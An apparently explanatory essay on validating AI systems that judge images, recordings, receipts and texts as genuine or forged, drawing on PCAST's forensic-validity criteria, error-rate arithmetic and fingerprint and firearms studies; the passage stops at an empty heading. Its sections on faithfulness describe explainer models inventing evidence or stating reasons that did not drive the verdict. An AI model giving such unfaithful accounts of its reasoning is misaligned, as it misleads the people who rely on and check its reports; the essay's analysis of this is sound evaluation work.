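# Validating AI systems that give forensic verdicts with explanations

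## What are these systems and what do they claim?

Explainable forensic AI systems examine an image, recording, document or text, declare it genuine, forged or machine-made, and give written reasons. Most older detection programs return only a label or a score. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) adds explanations because a bare score is of limited use to a journalist or content moderator who has to say why an image failed. The verdict is the system's conclusion about the item. The detector produces the verdict, or the score behind it, and the explainer writes the reasons. One model may do both jobs.

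In an invented case, a driver files an insurance claim for a bumper repair and uploads a photograph of the garage's receipt. The insurer's system returns the verdict "forged" and gives one reason: the digits in the total are in a different font from the rest of the receipt.

The setting is real enough. The software company SAS, in SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, describes a pipeline it built for an insurer facing a surge of fraudulent receipt images. The pipeline reads the text off the image, runs forensic image analysis and has a language model reason over the results. A risk score then supports automatic approval, referral to a person or rejection, and overlays on the image show investigators the suspicious areas. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports a growing number of claims that rest on AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance.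 (Its headline figure for 2025, more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, covers claims fraud of every kind.)

The people who might act on the receipt verdict need different things from it. The claims handler has to pay, ask for more documents or refuse, so needs to know how often the system flags genuine receipts. An investigator needs to know which digits and which font to check, and whether the garage's own copy looks the same. If the driver sues over a refusal, a judge needs to know whether the method works and whether the system actually based its verdict on the font.

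The consequences can be serious. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many American property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, and that state rules often require insurers to report fraud. Insurers also consider referring repeated, clear fraud to law enforcement. The briefing also warns insurers against wrongly denying legitimate claims. One risk it lists of denying a claim entirely is that the insurer must show intentional deception rather than a mistake. A font mismatch alone cannot show intent, because someone at the garage may have corrected a typing error.

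### What the systems examine

In the *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), entrants produce two explanations of each still image. One lists concrete cues, such as mismatched lighting or malformed text, for forensic analysts and expert moderators. The other gives lay users the main evidence in short, plain language. For video, *EDVD-LLaMA* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that samples eight clips of nine frames each and combines them with measurements of the face before it writes its reasoning.

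Speech systems point to stretches of time and bands of frequency. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, produced about 65,000 explanations for partly synthetic recordings in which the synthetic segments are labelled. They concentrated on fake clips because explaining why a recording is genuine, which they liken to proving innocence, tends to come down to "no anomaly found". The image challenge nevertheless requires reasons for real pictures too, such as coherent lighting. Such reasons may be weak evidence, since a good fake may also have coherent lighting.

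*Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) describes the GenText-Forensics Challenge, which covers documents, the category that includes receipts. The challenge scores entries separately on detection, locating the altered pixels, the quality of the explanation and the quality of the report.

In plain text the evidence is statistical, because there are no visual clues such as fonts or shadows. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that lets a user paste in up to 512 words. It returns the probability that a machine wrote them and the features that raised or lowered that probability, such as average word length and how predictable the sentences are to a language model.

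The last group is figures in research papers. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,054 questions about spliced, duplicated, AI-generated or otherwise manipulated figures. Most come from forgeries the researchers made, but 152 come from real cases in retracted papers.

### Three designs

The sentence about the font could come out of any of three designs, and it means something different in each.

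**One model analyses the document and writes the report.** *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images, sound or video as input, to examine receipts, contracts and similar documents. The model reads the text and notes its position, then looks for visual anomalies and then for contradictions in the text. It checks the two sets of findings against each other, drops the weak ones, matches the rest to coordinates and writes a report. In the worked example, a baseball card, the model identifies irregular font rendering in the player's name and a printed batting average of .381, when the card's 135 hits in 480 at-bats give about .281.

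The verdict in DocShield becomes final only when the model writes the report, which also contains the coordinates and the rationale. Sun and colleagues' video system separates the steps more clearly, writing the rationale first and the answer afterwards. When it answers, the model receives the video again along with the rationale, so it could reach the verdict without using what it wrote. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector that can also give its verdict without written reasons. Training it to write reasons before answers does seem to affect how it decides, though the mechanism is still an open question.

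**A detector produces the verdict and a language model explains it.** NOTAI.AI, for example, computes 22 numbers from the text: fifteen for style and readability, six for the predictability of its sentences, and one score from a separate neural network. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these into a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a verdict. A standard attribution method then calculates how much each number contributed, and a language model describes the largest contributions in sentences but cannot change the verdict. FOX, the image system in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, applies the same separation to training by fixing the verdict before the explainer is trained.

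How well an explanation reflects the detector's reasons depends largely on what the detector passes to the explainer. NOTAI.AI's explainer receives the actual contributions to the verdict. In *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026), the detector passes on its yes-or-no decision. If the insurer's explainer gets only the word "forged" and the photograph, it has to find its own reasons. The explainer would then have found the font mismatch itself, and we would not know whether the detector had responded to the font.

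The speech system falls in between. A vision model first turns heatmaps of what influenced the detectors into short summaries of the suspicious times and frequencies. The explainer then gets the recording, those summaries and the three acoustic features that counted most in another, simpler detector. It is instructed to put the audio first and treat the rest as supporting signals. Li and colleagues kept only the fake clips that all their detectors had classified correctly. That is sensible for building a dataset, but it leaves out the cases a court would worry about most, where the explainer has to justify a mistake.

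**An agent runs forensic tools and reports on their results.** *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Siena in which seven specialist detectors first run on the image. A separate "auditor" model then checks each detector's output and discards any that does not apply, such as a face-swap detector's score for a picture without a face. Finally, a "judge" model reads the remaining outputs, looks at the image, gives the verdict and names the detector whose evidence it treats as decisive.

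So the judge determines the verdict, whatever the detectors' scores. Replacing Google's Gemma 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, with the same detectors and auditors, raised the share of authentic images that the system classified as authentic from 47% to 82% on material new to all the detectors.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFoX*, ran four detectors over seven image collections and found that the detectors disagreed on 43.1% of the samples. To settle these disagreements, the researchers' agent gives each detector weight according to its past record on similar images.

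Other agents choose their tools as they go. *ForgeryVCR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can call up maps of compression, sensor noise and frequency patterns, or zoom in on a region, when a first look is ambiguous. The agent receives the results as images and then decides. Wang, Chen and colleagues use images because they think forcing a model to describe pixel-level traces in words leads it to invent evidence.

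### Three claims in one output

Whatever the system's design, an output such as "forged, because the font in the total does not match" contains three claims, any of which can be true while another is false. The claims are that the receipt is forged (correctness), that the mismatch is on the receipt (grounding), and that the mismatch led the system to its verdict (faithfulness).

| What happened with the receipt | Verdict right? | Mismatch there? | Real reason for the verdict? |
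|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changed the total, in a matching font. The detector responded to disturbed pixels, and the explainer made up the mismatch. | Yes | No | No |
| The receipt is genuine. The garage's till prints totals in a second font, and the detector responded to that. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The driver changed the total, and the font differs. The detector responded to the file's compression, and the explainer noticed the font afterwards. | Yes | Yes | No |
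| The receipt is genuine and has one font. The photograph is blurred, and the model took one font for two and decided on that basis. | No | No | Yes, though the reason is false |

Real systems fail in similar ways. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a test in which models compare pictures, found that models can correctly detect a difference but describe it falsely, for example by calling a change of colour a change of position. The Siena results give a rough count for forensic images. Of 100 manipulated images, the system with the GPT-5 judge flagged 86, but it credited a detector suited to the kind of manipulation present for only 72. The other 14 were labelled correctly on the wrong evidence, which Li and colleagues call a verdict "right only by accident".

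The compression case is harder to notice because everything a person can check looks correct. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which deals with forged photographs in marketplace reviews, explains how it can arise. Genuine and synthetic photographs reach a test collection by different routes, so a detector can get a perfect score using only the traces those routes leave. A heatmap that outlines the right object therefore doesn't prove that the object caused the verdict.

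Even when the verdict is right and the evidence is there, what caused the verdict matters once somebody disputes the stated reason. Suppose the system cites the font of the total on a garage receipt, and the garage owner testifies that the till has always printed totals in that font. If the font caused the verdict, the verdict no longer has a basis. But if compression caused it, the testimony doesn't affect the real basis, which nobody has examined because the system's explanation didn't mention it.

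*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with the distinction between a plausible explanation, which satisfies people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A font mismatch is a very plausible explanation because a human examiner might look for one, but its plausibility doesn't show that it is faithful.

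Improving one property may damage another. AgentFoX's final step checks the stated reasons against the recorded evidence and rewrites any that do not fit. The new reasons should match the evidence better, but they may reflect less accurately what determined the verdict.

Published claims about these systems need careful reading because they don't use terms consistently. Two model judges rated 94.5% and 98.6% of NOTAI.AI's explanations as "faithful", by which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues mean faithful to the detector evidence that the explainer received. They say this does not measure whether the verdict is correct. In DocShield, "grounding" mainly means drawing boxes around altered text, but the training score called "grounding" also rewards a correct verdict.

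### Counting errors

To test correctness, a tester needs items whose ground truth, meaning whether each is genuine or fake, is known independently of the system. The surest way is to make the fakes or take them from a source with a known history, as the Siena group did. That was impossible for the real cases in THEMIS, so three experts in image forensics reviewed each paper, and the ground truth there is careful expert opinion. For the driver's receipt, the ground truth might come from the garage's ledger.

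The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that the system wrongly declares fake. NOTAI.AI flagged 71 of 1,340 human-written texts (5.3%), which came from the same collection as its training data. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of fakes that the system catches. NOTAI.AI's sensitivity was 96.4%.

Neither rate is much use without the other. When the Siena group replaced its models with a rule that averaged the detectors' scores, the rule caught every manipulated image in the unfamiliar set but also flagged 93 of the 100 authentic ones. An insurer that bought such a system on its detection rate alone would accuse nearly every honest customer.

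Some systems may also decline to decide, which is called an inconclusive result. THEMIS accepts "Not Sure" as an answer, whereas the Siena judge has to choose between authentic and manipulated. The SAS pipeline's referral to a person serves much the same purpose as an inconclusive. Declining can be the right response to a blurred photograph, but it also lets a system lower its error count by skipping the hard items. A receipt checker that refers four receipts in ten to a person and makes few mistakes on the rest may show the same number of errors as one that decides all ten, so a buyer also needs to know the number of inconclusives.

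## What makes a forensic method valid?

Forensic scientists faced this question about human examiners long before anyone asked it about software. In the United States, the debate took its present form with the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), which Congress had ordered. The committee found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. For many other methods, it found few published studies of validity.

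In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more science could do about the problem. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) sets criteria for validity and reviews seven methods against them. Analysis of DNA from one or two people passed, and so did fingerprint comparison, though with a false positive rate that PCAST thought higher than many jurors would expect. Software for more complex DNA mixtures passed within limits. Firearms comparison fell short because it had only one properly designed study. Bite mark, shoeprint and microscopic hair comparison lacked adequate support.

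All seven are feature-comparison methods, which try to establish whether a sample from a crime scene came from a particular source. A receipt checker instead sorts single items into genuine and fake. The criteria still carry over fairly directly, with "fake" replacing "same source" and "genuine" replacing "different source", because they concern how to find out how often a method errs.

### Foundational validity

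PCAST calls a method foundationally valid if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. It defines the three terms as follows:

- **Repeatable:** with known probability, an examiner gets the same result when analysing samples from the same sources.
- **Reproducible:** with known probability, different examiners get the same result when analysing the same samples.
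- **Accurate:** with known probabilities, an examiner gets the right result both for samples from the same source and for samples from different sources.

A method may be imperfect under these definitions, as long as somebody has measured how imperfect it is.

PCAST's definition of repeatability refers to samples from the same source, whereas *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* uses the term more narrowly, for one examiner's decisions on the same prints. The difference matters for software. A receipt checker with no random element meets the narrower definition automatically, because it returns the same score every time it receives the same file. It could easily fail PCAST's definition by giving different results for two photographs of one receipt, perhaps taken in different light.

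Foundational validity requires a consistent procedure for identifying features, comparing them and deciding when they are similar enough to declare a match (the "matching rule"). It also requires several independent studies that measure the procedure's false positive rate and sensitivity.

PCAST holds that without those rates, a similarity between two samples has no value as evidence. It cites Judge John Potter, who wrote in an early DNA case, *U.S. v. Yee* (1991), that without a probability, jurors cannot tell whether a shared pattern is as ordinary as a portrait having two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa. Some courts have admitted comparison evidence because jurors can see the features for themselves, and PCAST considers that reasoning a fallacy. The same problem arises with the font on the driver's receipt. A juror can see the mismatch in an enlargement and find it convincing, but can't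 tell by looking how many tills print the totals on genuine receipts in a second font.

A study that is meant to supply the error rates has to satisfy six conditions:

1. It uses many examiners and a large collection of samples with known answers. The samples resemble those in real cases in quality and come from the relevant populations.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers.
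3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance and do not change them after seeing the results.
4. People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
5. Other scientists can obtain the data, the software and the results.
6. Separate groups have carried out several such studies and reached similar conclusions.

Published work has violated even the more obvious requirements for validity. In a 1978 hair-comparison study, a trainee declared four matches, three of them wrong. He withdrew one of the wrong matches after consulting colleagues. Two experienced examiners then looked at the hairs in the other two wrong matches, and each ruled out a different one. A Justice Department document later counted only one error by the trainee.

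The AI systems described so far have difficulty meeting the fourth condition, because most of the published figures come from the people who built them. PCAST found the same situation with DNA software. It considered developers' tests of their own programs entirely proper, but also wanted tests by groups unconnected to the developers.

PCAST holds that experience, professional certification, codes of ethics and a long record of casework cannot replace such studies. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had come to light. An insurer should be just as wary of a vendor who offers a million processed claims and a handful of complaints as proof of accuracy, because a customer who gives up on a small claim leaves no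 record of the error.

### Validity as applied

A sound method can still fail in a particular case, for example because someone swaps two samples. PCAST therefore adds a second requirement, validity as applied. (It meant the two kinds of validity to correspond to two clauses of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony.)

The examiner must have shown in tests that they can apply the method reliably. Other scientists must be able to review the procedures, results and notes from the case to check that the examiner applied it reliably there too. Ideally, PCAST would have laboratories slip test samples into ordinary casework, much as the Transportation Security Administration tests its screeners by sending weapons through airport checkpoints. The examiner must also report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, show that the samples in the studies are relevant to the case, and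 claim no more than the studies support.

This requirement for relevant samples can decide a case. An addendum to the PCAST report (2017) describes a murder prosecution in upstate New York in which two competing programs reached different conclusions about a DNA sample to which the defendant might have contributed about 1%. Published tests supported such programs for mixtures of three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least 20%, so this sample was far outside the tested range. The judge excluded the evidence because the testing was insufficient, and the defendant was later acquitted.

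Similarly, a detector that has done well on flatbed scans may still be right about photographs that a messaging app has compressed, but its accuracy on the scans is little guide to how often.

### Is a neural detector objective or subjective?

PCAST divides methods into objective and subjective ones and asks for different proof for each. In an objective method, every procedure is defined in enough standardised, quantifiable detail that a machine could carry it out, or people could with little or no judgement. A subjective method depends on human judgement at key points, such as deciding which features to look at or how much similarity is enough.

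Researchers can validate an objective method by measuring how well each step works. The steps of a subjective method take place inside the examiner's head, in what PCAST calls a "black box", so researchers can't measure them individually. They need a black-box study instead, in which they give many examiners many items with known answers and count the errors.

Most of these detectors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training rather than on hand-written rules. There is a good case for calling them objective, because they are automated, their arithmetic is fixed, and a numerical threshold turns their scores into verdicts. PCAST expected automated image analysis to make fingerprint and firearms comparison objective, and it classed the DNA-mixture programs as objective.

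The argument against is that PCAST also requires the features, the comparison and the matching rule each to be precisely defined. A network's weights define its calculations completely, but they don't correspond to anything an outsider could measure on the receipt. Nobody wrote a rule about fonts, and the network may not have learned one. The DNA programs, by contrast, model quantities that a laboratory can name and vary, such as the number of people in a mixture, so a critic can challenge one assumption at a time. Human judgement also affects a neural detector earlier, when its makers choose the training examples.

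Whether an AI system counts as an objective method depends partly on its design. NOTAI.AI, the text detector, comes fairly close because anyone can compute inputs such as average word length, although one of its 22 inputs is the score of another neural network. The Siena image system is much further from being objective, since its results changed so much when a different language model was used as the judge. If two human examiners differed that much on the same images, PCAST would call the method poorly reproducible.

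A vendor whose product counts as subjective has to test the whole system, from photograph to verdict, while one whose product counts as objective could argue for validating the parts separately, by showing that the text reader reads accurately and that the compression map reveals compression. Neural detectors seem to need the whole-system test. PCAST insisted on black-box studies because nobody can check an examiner's steps separately, and the same is true of a network's steps. The label makes little practical difference, since PCAST wanted even the "objective" DNA programs to be tested independently over a wide range of samples and their code to be checked for whether it implements the method correctly.

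The comparison with human examiners fails in one respect. A black-box study tests many examiners because they differ from one another, but a thousand copies of one detector count as only one examiner. A new version of the detector is arguably a new examiner, so the old version's error rates would not apply to it.

Treating the detector as a black box also leaves its written reasons untested, because a black-box study only counts right and wrong verdicts. If a receipt checker passed such a study, we would have some reason to trust its verdict that a receipt is forged, but no added reason to trust its explanation that the font does not match. With a fully objective method, by contrast, the reason for a verdict is the matching rule, which anyone can read.

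### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester gives the system 100 genuine receipts and it flags none of them. The measured false positive rate is 0%, but PCAST considers it misleading to give a jury that figure, because 100 receipts are only a sample. It wants the jury to hear the upper 95% confidence bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.

For a test without errors the bound takes two lines to derive. If the true false positive rate is *p* and the receipts are independent of one another, the system clears any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, and clears all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

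(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 100, the term 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970, so the bound is 3.0%. With *n* = 10, the term is about 0.741 and the bound is 26%. With *n* = 25, the bound is 11.3%, which PCAST gives as roughly 1 in 9. All three results agree with PCAST's figures. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians have other formulas, and the ones PCAST accepts give bounds from 1.9% to 3.2% for 100 error-free tests.

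PCAST adds that a reliable method should certainly have a false positive rate below 5%, and perhaps far below it. By the formula above, a system needs at least 59 tests without an error before its bound falls below 5%. When errors do occur, the bound is the false positive rate at which that many errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. NOTAI.AI's measured rate is 5.3% and its bound is about 6.4%, so both are above PCAST's limit.

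The derivation also assumes that the tests are independent. A hundred receipts from one till are more like one test repeated a hundred times, so a clean result on them provides very little evidence about other tills.

### From the method to the single claim

The claims handler has one receipt and wants to know how likely it is to be forged. That probability depends on both the error rates and the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the claims.

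In an invented example, an insurer runs 10,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, through a system with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 flagged claims, 95 (32%) are fraudulent. About two in three flagged customers are honest, even though the system wrongly flags only 2% of honest customers. The handler needs to know the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which is easy to confuse with the share of honest customers who are flagged. The system is very reliable when it clears a claim, since only 5 of the 9,707 cleared claims are fraudulent.

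The likelihood ratio gives the same answer and separates the detector's contribution from the base rate. It is the probability of a flag if the claim is fraudulent divided by the probability of a flag if the claim is genuine, here 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The odds of fraud before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 47.5 gives odds of 47.5 to 99, which is a probability of 47.5 / (47.5 + 99) = 32%.

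Now suppose the insurer runs the system only on claims its staff already find suspicious, a fifth of which are fraudulent. The odds of fraud before a flag are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is still 47.5, so the odds after a flag are 47.5 to 4, which makes fraud 92% likely. The probability differs from before only because the system is run on a different set of claims.

Uncertainty about the error rate also makes the chance of fraud uncertain. If the insurer's only evidence about false positives were 100 tests that produced none, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 32, and the chance of fraud in the unselected pile would fall from 32% to 24%.

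PCAST doubted that courts could easily use this arithmetic. People may disagree widely about the odds before the test, and many jurors may not follow how those odds affect the result. Some commentators therefore prefer to give jurors the measured rates and let them weigh those rates against the other evidence. A juror might reason that the test is wrong only once in a hundred times, but that two witnesses put the defendant a thousand miles away, so the test was probably wrong in this case.

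Many systems report a probability instead of a bare verdict, and the probability is useful only if it is calibrated. Of the receipts that a well-calibrated system rates 90% likely to be forged, about 90% are forged. To check this, a tester can take items with known answers, group them by the stated probability, and count the forgeries in each group.

Calibration holds only for the mix of items on which it was checked. Test collections often contain about as many fakes as genuine items. On an evenly split collection, a flag from the invented system would be right 98% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully print "98%" next to the verdict. In the insurer's unselected pile, the same flag is right 32% of the time. The insurer can correct for this difference by working back to the likelihood ratio and applying its own base rate, provided that the system's error rates are the same on its claims.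 A system that gave every claim in the pile a 1% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't separate fraudulent claims from genuine ones.

Likelihood ratios need testing too. The developers of the two DNA programs disagreed about this when they met PCAST. John Buckleton, of STRmix, accepted that such programs need tests on different kinds of mixture. Mark Perlin, of TrueAllele, argued that tests were unnecessary because his software's likelihood-ratio approach could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics is sound, but each ratio depends on the program's assumptions about the data and will be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

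### The dispute over the criteria

In its *Comments* on the 2016 report, dated the day the report was released, the FBI objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria without showing that scientists accept them, had not explained how many black-box studies were enough, and had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to qualify. The FBI also rejected proficiency testing, the regular testing of individual examiners, as the only way to establish validity as applied. It noted that the National Research Council had recommended blind tests to check individual workers, not to determine error rates. This last objection is partly misplaced, since PCAST had also written that proficiency tests are not meant to estimate a method's error rate.

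Two months later the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama. It complained that PCAST demanded independent studies even though Eric Lander, who chaired PCAST's working group, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which had long argued that faulty forensic comparisons contributed to wrongful convictions. The working group also had no forensic scientists. The association's main legal argument was that PCAST had wrongly treated pattern comparison as part of metrology, the science of measurement. It argued that examiners offer technical or specialised knowledge, which the Supreme Court allows judges to assess by the experience of the discipline, without proof of scientific validity.

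PCAST replied to its critics in an addendum in January 2017. It had invited them to send in the missing studies and received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, said in late December that it had no further studies to offer. Many respondents argued that a method could be validated without testing it in realistic conditions, but none named another way to validate it. PCAST concluded that empirical testing is "the only way" to show that a method is valid.

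PCAST clearly had the stronger argument about the missing studies. The FBI's question about how many studies are needed was fairer. PCAST's answer was at least two properly designed studies, to show that a result can be reproduced. That purpose is sensible, but the number two is rather arbitrary.

The U.S. Department of Justice addressed the subject again in January 2021, stating that pattern comparison is not metrology (the science of measurement), that there is no single scientifically recognised way to validate a method, and that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies forensic examiners, responded in Temple Law School's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021) that attacking the use of error rates amounts to attacking scientific measurement. He said he had written about the difficulties to point out limitations, not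 to give up on the science.

The department was right about single error rates, and its point also applies to AI detectors, but that is a reason to measure performance under more conditions. The argument about metrology would not help the maker of a detector much, because a program that returns a score produces a measurement and has no professional experience to support its result.

A committee that develops standards for fingerprint work raised a friendlier objection. It feared that the emphasis on black-box studies would draw money away from research into how examiners decide, the research that could eventually turn a subjective method into an objective one. PCAST agreed for methods with established error rates. For the rest, it saw two options: test the subjective method before testifying about it, or drop that testimony and develop an objective method.

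In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) propose that validity comes in degrees. They also separate it from accuracy because, in their view, validity is a property of a defined method, not of the results people achieve. Fingerprint examiners can be very accurate, but their standard procedure does not specify how many features they need or what kind, so a measured error rate reflects a mixture of personal approaches. Eyewitnesses do much worse, and about a third of them pick out a person known to be innocent even when the police follow the best procedures. Quigley-McBride and Blackall still place eyewitness identification higher on the continuum than fingerprint comparison, because decades of experiments have shown which line-up procedures work better and under what conditions.

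That ranking is open to question. In the published peer review of Quigley-McBride and Blackall's paper, one reviewer objected that the paper never clearly defined a black-box study and risked holding fingerprint research to a higher standard than eyewitness research.

A neural detector would have an unusual place on such a continuum. Its method stays fixed until someone updates it, so its error rates describe exactly the method in use, which is not true of fingerprint examiners. The other kind of knowledge, about when the method works and why, is mostly missing. A continuum also gives judges no cut-off for admitting or excluding evidence. For other users, PCAST's definition is already more flexible than its critics allowed, because it ties the necessary accuracy to the intended use. PCAST accepted that investigators may follow leads from exploratory methods that would not be good enough for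 a trial. On that basis, an insurer could use a lightly tested detector to decide which receipts a person should look at, but would need much stronger evidence before refusing a claim because of it.

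## What did error-rate studies of human examiners find?

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison partly because of a black-box study that the FBI ran with Noblis, a non-profit research organisation. The FBI wanted such a study because in 2004 it had arrested an American, Brandon Mayfield, after wrongly matching his fingerprint to one connected with the Madrid train bombings. An internal committee later recommended black-box testing.

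### Fingerprints

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave on objects by accident, and a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 "mated" pairs and from different fingers in 224 "nonmated" pairs. The researchers took the nonmated pairs from difficult comparisons that came up in searches of an FBI database of 58 million people.

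An examiner first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use, and answered "no value" if it was not. Otherwise the examiner compared the two prints and chose identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive.

The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 nonmated comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.1%. False negatives, in which an examiner wrongly excludes a mated pair, were far more common. They occurred in 7.5% of mated comparisons, and 85% of the 169 examiners made at least one. Ulery and colleagues point out that examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as the more serious mistake.

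Results varied considerably across prints and examiners. Four of the five latent prints involved in false identifications came from galvanised metal treated with light grey powder, compared with only 18% of the nonmated latents. On nonmated pairs, one examiner reached a conclusion 7% of the time and another 96% of the time, though chance accounts for some of that spread. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) attributes such differences to each examiner's implicit threshold for making a decision. Years of experience had no measurable effect on accuracy.

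The 7.5% is the share of mated pairs that examiners wrongly excluded. About 11% of the exclusions in that test were wrong. Even an official summary, the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), takes the 7.5% to mean that examiners who excluded a common source were wrong nearly 8 times in 100. It misreads the 0.1% in the same way, but the discrepancy is smaller, since about 0.2% of the identifications were wrong.

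The successor study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), used pairs from the FBI's newer and larger database. A larger database can turn up more similar-looking prints from the wrong person, so the researchers wanted to know whether false identifications had become more common. They assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 20 mated and 80 nonmated, and received 14,224 responses. To and Cuellar (2026) give the number of responses of each kind in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

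| Answer | Mated pairs (2,830 responses) | Nonmated pairs (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false positives) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false negatives) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had increased. The false negative rate looks somewhat better than in 2011. It was 4.2% of all responses, including "no value", compared with 5.3% in 2011 on the same basis. Sensitivity was only 62.6%, because examiners declined to decide on a third of the mated pairs.

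One participant made most of the false identifications. Without that person, the measured false positive rate would have been less than half as high.

No two examiners made the same false identification in either study, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught these errors. Wrong exclusions are harder to catch. In the 2025 study, other examiners repeated 15% of them, and in the 2011 study, 15 of the 18 examiners who saw one distorted mated pair wrongly excluded it. A second opinion still helps a lot, but less than it would if such errors were independent. With independent errors, two examiners would both wrongly exclude a mated pair about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimate 0.85%.

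Examiners also sometimes disagree with their own earlier decisions. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that 72 participants from the 2011 study were retested after about seven months, without being told that they had seen the pairs before. They repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated none of the four false identifications but 30% of their wrong exclusions.

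### Firearms

A gun leaves microscopic marks on the bullets it fires and the cartridge cases it ejects. Examiners compare these marks to judge whether two items came from the same gun. PCAST had found only one properly designed study of these comparisons, and the FBI and the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory carried out a much larger one.

*Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes how the researchers made the comparisons difficult. They chose guns and steel ammunition that tend to produce poor marks. Many of the barrels and slides were made consecutively, so their marks were likely to look alike. Each comparison set contained one questioned item and two items known to come from a single gun. Everything in a set came from the same make and model of gun, so examiners could not rule out a match by calibre alone. About a third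 of the sets were true matches, and a questioned item might have no match, so examiners could not work out answers by elimination.

The staff who dealt with the examiners knew nothing about the specimens. The examiners knew they were in a study, and the researchers told them to work without the second check that many laboratories require.

*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports 20,130 comparisons by 173 examiners. Of these, 8,640 measured accuracy, and the rest measured repeatability and reproducibility. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) published the accuracy results in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. The table merges their three grades of inconclusive and leaves out a small number of unsuitable or unclear responses.

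| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

After allowing for differences between examiners, Monson and colleagues estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The false negative rates were 2.87% and 1.87%. Again a few examiners made many of the errors, with six accounting for 33 of the 112. About 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets, and about 79% made none on cartridge cases.

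When the specimens came from different guns, examiners most often answered "inconclusive", doing so for 65% of the bullet sets and 51% of the cartridge-case sets. One reason is that 7% of the examiners worked under laboratory rules that did not let them exclude a gun based on microscopic marks. The specimens were also difficult to judge. Whether firearms examiners have a low error rate depends heavily on how one counts these inconclusive answers.

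### How to count an inconclusive

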